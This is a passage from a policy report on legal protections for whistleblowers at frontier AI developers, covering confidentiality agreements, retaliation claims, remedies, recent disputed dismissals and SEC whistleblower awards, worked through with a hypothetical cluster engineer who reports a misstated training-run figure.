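One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. In a letter of 1 July, they asked it to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023. An employee who has to ask permission warns the company before the regulator hears anything. The SEC does not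 appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

### What companies have changed since

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). That October, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) stated that the company does not forbid staff to "provide documents or other information to" any agency that enforces laws or regulations. This permission matters more to someone who knows about a hidden training run than the end of the non-disparagement clauses does, because it covers confidential evidence.

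Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's policy for lacking detail about protection and for routing reports through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company. OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had sent the company detailed criticisms and now considers the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

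Anthropic has also published a whistleblowing policy, which treats internal reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, as legally protected. AIWI could not yet tell which law provided that protection. It also found that four of the six major AI companies published no whistleblowing policy. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models encourages companies to remind workers of their whistleblowing policy every year.

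A published policy makes it harder for a company to claim that an employee betrayed it by calling a regulator. But the company can rewrite its own policy, so staff also need legal protections.

### Four legal limits on secrecy

The SEC has the most developed rule, Rule 21F-17. In force since August 2011, it forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with" the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. Foley & Lardner's *SEC's Focus on Whistleblower Protection Practices Continues* (2024) explains that the rule came out of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and was meant to encourage people to report.

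Proskauer's *SEC Announces Enforcement Action Regarding Employee Confidentiality Agreement* (2015) describes the first settlement under the rule. KBR, an engineering contractor, had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. It paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. Katz Banks Kumin's *SEC Enforcement Action for Rule 21F-17(a) Violations* reports that Monolith Resources paid $225,000 in September 2023 because its separation agreements made employees give up any government award for their information. Monolith was a private company, so staying private does not exempt AI developers from the rule.

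J.P. Morgan Securities paid a much larger penalty in January 2024 over confidentiality terms in agreements with clients. The $18 million was then a record for breaking this rule alone, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Adviser/Broker-Dealer for Alleged Whistleblower Protection Rule Violations*. Seyfarth notes that the firm also told 362 clients they were free to talk to the authorities.

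Most of these sums would be small for a frontier developer. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, Monolith's penalty would pay for about two and a quarter hours on a 50,000-chip cluster. The rule is still useful because it lets the SEC act against a clause before it has stopped anyone from reporting. But it covers only securities violations, so an engineer who reported a hidden run would need some reason to think that the company had misled investors, perhaps by assuring them that it complied with every reporting law.

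The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of any law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training run's token count or schedule could qualify. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. If a company leaves notice of the immunity out of a confidentiality contract, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from a person it failed to notify.

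The Act does not mention claims for breach of contract. Courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime, but that person may have to go to court to get such a ruling. The immunity also depends on a suspected violation, so it would not cover a report about a model that is dangerous but legal.

Under SB 53 (section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it), a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making the reports that the section protects. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

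These contract rules leave out the cluster engineer, who is probably not a covered employee. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops staff from reporting violations to the government, but does not mention contracts. An NDA that every employee must sign looks much like a policy, so the engineer would have a good argument that the section forbids one that blocks such reports. Independent contractors and outside evaluators cannot rely on either section to escape their NDAs with the developer.

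The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by making its rights impossible to waive by contract. Sayidali and colleagues note that it would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

Unlike the SEC's rule, a ban on waivers gives people a defence only after they have spoken, so a misleading clause could still frighten someone who never consulted a lawyer. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes to fix this by forbidding employers to adopt such clauses. Congress could add that rule to the bill, with a penalty that applies even if no one has come forward.

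The table shows which disclosures of confidential information each measure would cover, assuming that the federal bill passed as introduced.

| Disclosure | Rule 21F-17 | Defend Trade Secrets Act | SB 53's contract rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the SEC, that the developer misled investors about a run | Yes | Yes, against trade-secret claims | Covered employees only | Probably |
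| To the Commerce Department, that the developer knowingly gave it a false figure | No | Yes, against trade-secret claims | Covered employees only | Yes |
| To California's Attorney General, that an SB 53 document is missing | No | Yes, against trade-secret claims | Covered employees only | Only if it also involves a federal breach, danger or security lapse |
| To the European AI Office, that a model went unreported | No | No | No | No |
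| To a newspaper, about any of these | No | No | No | No |

Anyone who goes to the press risks being sued as well as fired, even if the story is accurate and the authorities have already ignored the same information.

### An engineer with scheduler logs

Suppose a developer voluntarily tells the Commerce Department that the 58-day run in the earlier example used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the true total. A cluster engineer in San Francisco has logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. The logs show how many chips were assigned to the run and for how long. The engineer also knows from colleagues that utilisation was normal, and so has reasonable cause to suspect that the developer made a false statement to a federal agency.

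No law gives the engineer a general right to copy the employer's files. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects disclosure but does not excuse unlawful access to them. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it could not yet tell whether he would use them only to report wrongdoing. A federal court in California was more sympathetic in *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), letting a bank's internal auditor argue that public policy excused his taking documents, as long as they were reasonably necessary for his report.

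The safest evidence is what the engineer can write down without copying anything, such as the training job's name and where the company stores the logs. Investigators can then demand the originals. If the company may soon delete the logs, the engineer might be justified in copying a short extract that they can open in the normal course of work. Downloading the whole archive would be much harder to defend, because it would contain other teams' projects and perhaps customers' data.

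The engineer could sensibly start with a lawyer, since the immunity covers confidential disclosures to lawyers, and then go to the Commerce Department, federal prosecutors or the California Attorney General. Showing the logs to a manager who already has access to them should not breach the NDA either, though it might alert the people who prepared the false figure. Sending the extract to a non-profit that advises whistleblowers is not safe unless one of its lawyers is representing the engineer. Sending it to the European AI Office is not safe either, because the American immunity covers disclosures to American officials but not to foreign ones.

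The folder may also contain the model's weights, or parameters. An investigator may need to know how many parameters there are, but not their values, so the weights would add almost nothing to the evidence. They may also be the company's most valuable asset, and a court would find it hard to believe that someone took them only to report that the company had given a wrong number. Moving them unnoticed is difficult because a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

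Export controls restrict who may see certain technical data. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Dates and chip counts are unlikely to be controlled, but an attached document about chip design might be. The engineer should leave such attachments out, and the lawyer would need to check who in the office could see any that were included.

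If the run was part of secret defence work and its logs were classified, the engineer could not use most of the ordinary reporting routes. It would be unlawful to give the logs to a private lawyer or state official who lacked clearance, and trade-secret immunity would not help. The usual recipients would be an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a federal agency, or the congressional intelligence committees, through secure procedures. Without describing the logs, the engineer could first ask the inspector general's office how to submit them.

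### How far developers' need for secrecy goes

Developers have good reasons to guard this information. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files, including some on the software that manages its AI clusters. Rivals could learn from a run's parameter count, data and training schedule how to get similar results for less money. Details of a cluster's location and defences could help someone steal a dangerous model. Outside testing also depends on secrecy, because developers give access only to evaluators they trust. The METR employee wanted a reputation for keeping agreements partly for that reason.

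These concerns do not apply equally to everything a company keeps confidential. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information in general, which includes internal discussions. A manager's message ordering staff to halve the reported FLOP figure is confidential, but it would not help a rival train a model. The true total is a closer case, since a rival could use it to estimate the developer's efficiency. Even so, a developer has little claim to withhold the figure from an authority legally entitled to it.

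Secure channels to officials address most of the concern that rivals will obtain trade secrets. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and the federal public-records law exempts trade secrets from disclosure. The risk of theft is harder to remove. Hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings in 2016, and a database of frontier training runs would be an attractive target. An agency does not need to collect model weights, and it can reduce the risk by asking whistleblowers for compute totals, dates and the location of records, then inspecting detailed logs at the developer's offices.

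The strongest reason to protect some disclosures to the press is that authorities may not act on what they receive through a secure channel. The Right to Warn signatories wanted this protection, and European law already provides it in limited circumstances. Developers can fairly object that an angry employee may reveal too much or misread the logs. A narrow exception could address much of this objection. If an authority failed to respond within a fixed time, the law could let an insider publish the fact that a company had misstated a training run, but not the run's data, design or location.

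The METR employee suggested a less confrontational option that would not require contacting a journalist. Companies would mark certain public commitments as "underlined statements" and display employees' anonymous corrections beside them. This would work well for published compute figures, because employees could warn readers that a number was wrong without revealing the right one. However, the company would have to agree, and it might still work out who wrote a correction.

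## Retaliation and what a whistleblower can recover

Whistleblower laws let someone dismissed for reporting bring a claim afterwards, but they seldom prevent the dismissal. Their value to an insider therefore depends on what the claim requires, how long it takes and how much of the loss the insider can recover.

### From dismissal to judgment

Suppose the San Francisco cluster engineer tells the Commerce Department that the developer reported half the true FLOP figure. Sixty days later the developer fires the engineer and says it did so because the engineer copied part of the scheduler logs.

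A retaliation claim first requires an adverse action, which is something the employer did that harmed the employee. Dismissal clearly qualifies. Taking an engineer off a project or cutting off their access to the computing cluster may qualify if it does real damage to their pay or prospects, but coldness from colleagues probably does not.

The engineer then has to complain to the right body in time. In California, the engineer can go to court or file with the state Labor Commissioner within one year, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. A Sarbanes-Oxley Act claim must start at the Labor Department, whose Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation under 25 federal statutes. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains that OSHA investigators check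 that the complaint meets the legal requirements, collect the employer's account and the employee's reply, and may interview witnesses. Either side can then ask an administrative law judge for a completely new hearing, and a board can review the judge's decision. The Department of Labor's *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025) sets out this process for a money-laundering statute, and Sarbanes-Oxley claims follow much the same steps.

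To win, the engineer must first meet the contributing-factor test by showing that the report more likely than not played some part in the dismissal. The timing of the dismissal can help prove this, as can a good performance review shortly before the report. The developer must also have known or suspected that the engineer was the source. Someone who reports anonymously is therefore less likely to suffer retaliation but will find it harder to prove.

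The developer can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, for legitimate reasons unconnected with the report. This means showing that the dismissal was highly probable even without the report. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer would have dismissed the engineer just for copying the logs, the developer would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under this one. The developer's treatment of other employees is likely to matter most. Its defence is weak if two colleagues copied similar files and got only a warning, but it may win if it has dismissed everyone it caught doing this, even if the report angered managers.

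*California SB 53* (2025) applies both steps to covered employees, and section 1102.6 of the Labor Code applies them to anyone suing under the state's general whistleblower law. Some courts had used a tougher test borrowed from discrimination cases until the state Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must use the section 1102.6 test, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

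The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes the same burdens of proof from an aviation statute, 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b). The text introduced in the US Senate applies them to complaints at the Labor Department, but its rules for court cases do not mention them. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies them to both. A developer could therefore argue that an engineer who goes to court must prove the dismissal would not have happened without the report. Congress could prevent that argument by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens in court.

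### Murray v. UBS and intent

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray was a research strategist who had to certify that his reports to UBS's customers reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him. UBS then dismissed him.

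A jury found for Murray, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", which the Supreme Court took to mean something like hostility. The justices unanimously reversed that ruling. They held that proof of hostility is one way to show that a report contributed to a dismissal, but that a whistleblower can win without it.

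This should help insiders at AI developers, where a manager may have no ill will towards the person who spoke. Suppose a manager removes an engineer because teammates have stopped sharing information with someone who talks to regulators. The manager may be trying to keep the team working, but the engineer's report is still the reason for the removal. As the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, Justice Alito added in a separate opinion that some proof of intent is still necessary, meaning that the protected conduct must have been a reason for the decision.

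The trial judge in Murray's case had told the jury that his report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, according to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court threw out the verdict again because it thought this wording was too loose and that the report had to have actually contributed to the dismissal.

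### Digital Realty v. Somers and the order of reports

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day filing deadline.

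Under the ruling, if an employee tells a manager on Monday that the company has misled investors about a training run, and the company dismisses the employee on Tuesday, a report to the SEC on Wednesday comes too late for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. SEC rules now require a written report before the retaliation. Employees who know this have a reason to go to the government first, even when the company could quickly correct an honest mistake in a token count.

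SB 53 and the federal AI bill avoid this problem by protecting suitable internal reports as well as reports to the authorities.

### What each law offers

The table assumes the report qualifies for protection. "California" combines SB 53 with the general Labor Code, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is shown as it was introduced.

| | California | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
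|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Yes | Yes, with seniority | Yes, with seniority | Yes, with seniority |
| Back pay | Single | Double, with interest | Single, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Other damages | For harm suffered | Compensatory damages | Special damages, which can include distress | None listed beyond legal costs |
| Legal fees | Yes, if the employee wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
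| Early order restoring the job | A court can grant one on reasonable cause | No injunction clause, but the Labor Department could probably order reinstatement | The Labor Department can order reinstatement | No special provision |
| Fines for retaliation | Up to $10,000 per employee per violation | None | No civil fine; a separate criminal offence covers some cases | The SEC can seek penalties |
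| Deadline | One year at the Labor Commissioner; generally three for a damages suit | Apparently 90 days at the Labor Department; six years or more for a suit | 180 days | Six years, or three from discovery, up to ten |
| Route to court | Direct | After 180 days without a final Labor Department decision | After 180 days without a final Labor Department decision | Direct |

The federal AI bill's deadlines may mislead whistleblowers. It gives them six years to sue, or longer if they discover the facts later, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, and the aviation procedure it borrows allows only 90 days. An engineer who spends four months looking for work before calling a lawyer could therefore lose the claim.

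Under the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), the $10,000 penalty goes to the employee. LawAI contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53, but accepts that damages and injunctions could do more to deter a company. Greenberg Traurig advises employers that covered employees can recover damages for any harm. The $10,000 penalty applies to breaches of section 1102.5, so it is unclear whether it would cover an employee punished for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

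The criminal offence in the Sarbanes-Oxley column could apply to the example. A person who deliberately harms someone's livelihood for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime can face up to 10 years in prison. This would cover retaliation against an engineer who tells a federal investigator about a knowingly false filing, but probably not against one who tells a congressional committee.

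### A $400,000 salary and $2 million of unvested equity

Suppose the dismissed engineer earned $400,000 a year, was out of work for 18 months, and had $2 million of unvested equity, shares the developer had promised on the condition that the engineer stayed. The engineer lost $600,000 in salary, so doubled back pay would be $1.2 million. If the engineer earned $200,000 from temporary work during those 18 months, a court would normally subtract it before doubling, which would reduce the back pay to $800,000.

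Recovering lost equity is much less certain. Gitau and colleagues report that the law on unvested equity in retaliation cases is sparse and contested, and that courts often treat such losses as speculative. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. Vested equity is easier to claim, although Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI showed that employees may fear losing that too.

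If the $2 million was due to vest evenly over four years, $750,000 of it would have vested during the 18 months. The table gives the totals before interest, fees and other damages.

| Equity that the court counts as back pay | Single back pay | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| The part that would have vested in 18 months | $1.35 million | $2.7 million |
| All of it | $2.6 million | $5.2 million |

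A court is unlikely to treat all of the equity as back pay, because most of it depended on future work. Reinstatement with seniority would put the engineer back on the vesting schedule. Without reinstatement, the engineer could seek the lost equity as damages, but would have to show how long the job would have lasted and what shares in a private company were worth.

Even if the engineer wins completely, recovering only the doubled salary would bring $1.2 million, less than half of the $2.6 million loss. Gitau and colleagues would expressly include equity in double back pay. That would close the largest gap, but doubling shares that have risen steeply could produce a windfall. A court could instead double only the salary and order the developer to deliver the lost shares, which would also avoid the need to value them.

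### Visas and a small industry

Many AI researchers in the United States work on visas that an employer sponsors, most commonly the H-1B. After dismissal they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Money awarded years later does little for those who have to leave. The federal AI bill prohibits retaliation at work but does not mention immigration status.

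Gitau and colleagues would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew a worker's visa petition because of a report. A worker with credible evidence of this would get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The protection is useful only if it begins when the worker files the complaint. It might attract some weak complaints from people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons, but the government could ask for documents showing what they reported and when.

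Blacklisting is harder to address. Few employers need someone who can run a very large cluster, so a warning from one manager to another could shut a whistleblower out of much of the job market, and rejected applicants rarely learn why.

The federal AI bill lists blacklisting as a form of retaliation, so it should cover a former employer that warns other companies not to hire the person. It probably does not cover a rival that quietly decides not to interview the person, because the rival has never been their employer. California forbids employers to punish staff for reports they made in an earlier job, but that rule is easiest to enforce after the new employer has hired them. An agency could help by keeping the source's identity confidential. This would also make a retaliation claim harder to prove, but for many insiders the protection would still be worth that drawback.

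### How often claims succeed

No AI-specific figures exist yet, so the best guide is the Labor Department's record on Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints. In fiscal year 2023, OSHA recorded 114 outcomes: 73 dismissals, 17 settlements, 12 moves to federal court, 10 withdrawals, and 2 findings of retaliation. Its figures for 2018 to 2023 add up to 803 outcomes, including 9 findings for the employee and 156 settlements. About 21% of cases ended with something for the employee, nearly always through a settlement.

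That share has changed little. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that 21% of the retaliation complaints OSHA closed in the 2007 fiscal year, under all the statutes OSHA enforces, had outcomes favorable to employees. GAO thought the true figure might be nearer 19%.

Employees rarely won formal decisions even when Sarbanes-Oxley was new. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's 2007 study, examined the first three years of claims under the law. According to The D&O Diary, the sample consisted of 470 cases filed between August 2002 and July 2005, 361 of which reached a decision, and 236 appeals. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. OSHA's figures for 2018 to 2023 give an even lower first-stage rate of 9 in 475, or about 2%, excluding settlements, withdrawals and cases that went to court.

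Moberly's explanation is more useful for drafting AI law than the rate itself. According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), administrative law judges found that more than 95% of cases failed on a legal threshold, because the employee had worked for a company the law didn't cover, reported misconduct it didn't cover, told the wrong person or missed the deadline. When OSHA did consider why employees had lost their jobs, employers won almost 90% of the time, and Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof, according to Compliance Week.

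Congress later doubled the 90-day deadline and extended the law to subsidiaries of public companies. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. AI law has thresholds that could similarly exclude employees before a generous contributing-factor test could help them, including SB 53's definition of a covered employee and the federal bill's condition that the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger.

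These rates give a rough idea of the risk an employee takes, but they do not measure how many complaints had merit. Employers have most reason to settle strong claims, which leaves weaker ones for OSHA to decide, and some employees who move to court win there. If the engineer had a 21% chance of recovering the full $1.2 million, the average recovery would be about $250,000, less than half the lost salary. Settlements for smaller sums would lower that average further.

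The process is also slow. In the 2025 fiscal year OSHA took on 3,352 cases and completed 3,245, and its open investigations had been running for an average of 151 days. Because those investigations were unfinished, a typical case must take longer than that, or about 300 days if every case took the same time. A hearing, a board review and an appeal may follow.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The administration has proposed moving 38 of them, along with responsibility for every retaliation statute except the main workplace-safety one, to a new Office of Civil Rights in 2027. This is still a proposal, and the Senate spared OSHA most of the cuts proposed for 2026, according to ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts*. If Congress passes the AI bill, complaints about training runs might well go to an office that is still being set up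 and has no AI specialists.

Going to court can take longer still. Mondaq's *A Review of Recent Whistleblower Developments* reports that Charles Erhart, the bank auditor whose copying of documents led to the public-policy argument in *Erhart v. BofI*, eventually won $1.5 million from a jury under Sarbanes-Oxley. He then asked for more than $7 million in legal fees. Few employees could fund a case like that themselves, so whether a lawyer takes it may depend on whether a losing employer has to pay the fees.

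### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed several people after they raised concerns, but it gave other reasons for the dismissals. The public record is not enough to tell who is right.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. By his account, he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a document he did not consider sensitive with outside researchers. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. A memo about poor security could concern a "security vulnerability" under the federal AI bill, though he would still have to show that he gave it to a recipient the bill recognises. Sharing the document outside the company would probably not be protected, but OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for that alone.

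In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". People familiar with her remarks said she had told colleagues that she opposed a planned mode for erotic conversations and doubted the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

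Opposing a product is not in itself a protected disclosure. Her reported concerns about child exploitation might qualify if she told someone with authority that she suspected a breach of the law. A court would then ask whether that disclosure contributed to her dismissal. If so, OpenAI would need clear and convincing proof that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway. How it had handled similar complaints would be important evidence.

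In the most recent dispute, OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers also said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

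"Breach of trust" could mean leaking a trade secret, which would be a legitimate reason for dismissal, or telling a regulator something the company wanted to keep private, in which case the dismissal could be illegal retaliation. Safety researchers are the people most likely to count as covered employees under SB 53. If these three worked in California and had reported a danger or violation to a recipient the law lists, they could ask a court for an early order. If they had gone only to outsiders or the press, they would probably have no claim under SB 53.

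### A 90-day presumption, larger fines and early injunctions

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption with evidence. They took the idea from the California Legislature's *CA SB497*, in force since January 2024. The engineer dismissed after 60 days would benefit, because the developer would have to explain the dismissal from the start. Moberly found that OSHA seldom sided with employees on causation, which suggests that a simple rule could help at that stage.

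A 90-day presumption of retaliation would probably have a modest effect. Close timing between a report and the employer's action is already good evidence under the contributing-factor test, and most disputes turn on whether the employer had another reason. A company could also wait until day 91. A presumption that lasted until the agency finished investigating the tip would be harder to avoid, but it would give an employee who expects dismissal more reason to file a doubtful report. California's presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct protected by the chapter containing section 1102.5. SB 53 put its own protections in a new chapter, so a covered employee who reports a danger may not be able to use the presumption.

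Fines based on revenue would make retaliation more expensive, and would matter to a large developer in a way that $1.2 million does not. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of an organisation's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and up to $10,000 for an individual. The maximum for each violation would be $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million and $400 million for one with revenue of $40 billion.

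The Labor Department might hesitate to impose a very large fine over one disputed dismissal, so guidance on how to set the amount would be as important as the maximum. The department would also impose the fine itself after an internal hearing, and a developer would probably argue that it has a right to a jury instead. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing SEC fines for securities fraud have that right. Congress could avoid the argument by having the department sue for the fine in court.

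Early injunctions seem the most useful of the three repairs, because they can help before the engineer runs out of money or has to leave the country. SB 53 already lets covered employees ask a court for one. The court must consider whether the dismissal will frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. LawAI reads the general Labor Code as making injunctions available to any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include them too.

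They may underrate the bill, which borrows an aviation procedure that lets the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, even while the employer contests the finding. But the department must investigate first, and in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006) a divided federal appeals court declined to enforce such an order under Sarbanes-Oxley. An express right to ask a court for an injunction would be faster and more secure.

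A developer will understandably object to restoring cluster access to someone it accuses of copying files. The court could instead order paid leave with continued vesting. The engineer would keep an income and should be able to keep a visa, and the developer could protect its systems until the court decides the case.

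## Government rewards: the SEC programme and its adaptation to AI

Even if the dismissed engineer in the earlier example won all the doubled back pay, they would recover less than half of what they lost. A whistleblower award can make up the rest, and it can also go to insiders whose employers never identified them. The best-known American scheme is run by the SEC, which has been able to pay for tips about securities violations since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Bills for other fields tend to copy this scheme, but it fits training-run reporting badly because the SEC pays a share of the money it collects from the violator, and the penalties for failing to report a run are small.

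### From tip to payment

Suppose a developer tells investors in a funding round that it complies with every AI reporting law, although its managers know it has hidden a large training run. A researcher who knows about both the claim and the hidden run can send the SEC a tip through its online form.

The tip must be voluntary. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency denies awards to people who come forward after it, or certain other authorities, have sent them a request on the same subject. The information must also be original, and the SEC denies awards for tips that its enforcement staff never saw or never used.

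To stay anonymous, the researcher has to file through a lawyer, who checks their identity and keeps a signed copy of the form. Many whistleblower lawyers work for a share of the award. The researcher has to identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them, but the agency leaves names out of the award orders it publishes.

The SEC can pay an award only if it wins or settles a case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. Sanctions include penalties, interest and disgorgement, which is the surrender of illegal profits. Whistleblowers can also receive awards based on money collected in some related cases, such as a federal prosecution, but not on a civil penalty that California collects under SB 53. The SEC posts a notice of each qualifying case, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award.

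Successful claimants share between 10% and 30% of the sanctions collected. The SEC pays more to people who provide important information, help during the investigation or first use the company's internal channels, though it does not require internal reporting. It pays less to people who delayed reporting unreasonably, took part in the misconduct or interfered with internal reporting. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay. If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and none of these reasons for a reduction applies, the SEC presumes that it will pay the full 30%.

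The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up to hold part of what violators pay, so an award does not reduce what harmed investors get back. The fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025. Because an award is a percentage of the money collected, the fund does not protect whistleblowers when a violator fails to pay. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had saved its staff a great deal of time, but paid nothing because it had collected nothing.

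### Culpable insiders and compliance staff

People who took part in a violation can still receive an award. A researcher who entered half the real token count on a manager's orders might qualify for a lower percentage, and the SEC made four reductions of this kind in fiscal year 2025. The manager who thought of the false figure would receive much less, because the SEC calculates awards without counting sanctions that the whistleblower has to pay personally or sanctions that the company owes mainly because of conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. A criminal conviction related to the case rules out an award, and sending a tip gives no immunity from prosecution.

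Compliance staff and internal auditors generally cannot claim for what they learn at work, and neither can outside firms that do these jobs for the company. Otherwise they would have a reason to take problems to the government instead of fixing them. The SEC makes exceptions if:

- they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors;
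- they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation;
- at least 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer.

These rules could exclude some of the best witnesses at an AI developer. A safety employee who checks whether the company follows its own framework may well count as compliance staff. The same person is likely to be a covered employee under SB 53, so some of the employees California protects most strongly could have difficulty claiming an award. The 120-day wait is about twice as long as the 58-day training run in the earlier example. A programme for AI could shorten the wait to two weeks, or waive it while a run is under way.

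### Recent tips and awards

The SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The year before, it received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from just two people, and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* puts total awards at about $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024.

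The totals vary so much because a few large cases dominate them. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone whose tip led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors. Even at the maximum rate, an award of that size requires at least $167 million in collected sanctions. The other 64 recipients that year averaged about $1.7 million.

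In its final decisions in fiscal year 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. Someone with detailed records could reasonably expect better odds, since some of the unsuccessful claimants had little connection with the case. This rate is a slightly better guide to an insider's chances than dividing 65 awards by 26,000 tips, which is misleading because most awards follow tips from earlier years and many tips do not lead to a claim.

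Awards may shrink in the next few years. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $343 million in civil penalties, down from 784 actions and $1.58 billion in 2023. Awards follow penalties, often by several years, so whistleblowers may not yet have felt most of that decline.

### When a misreported run is a securities violation

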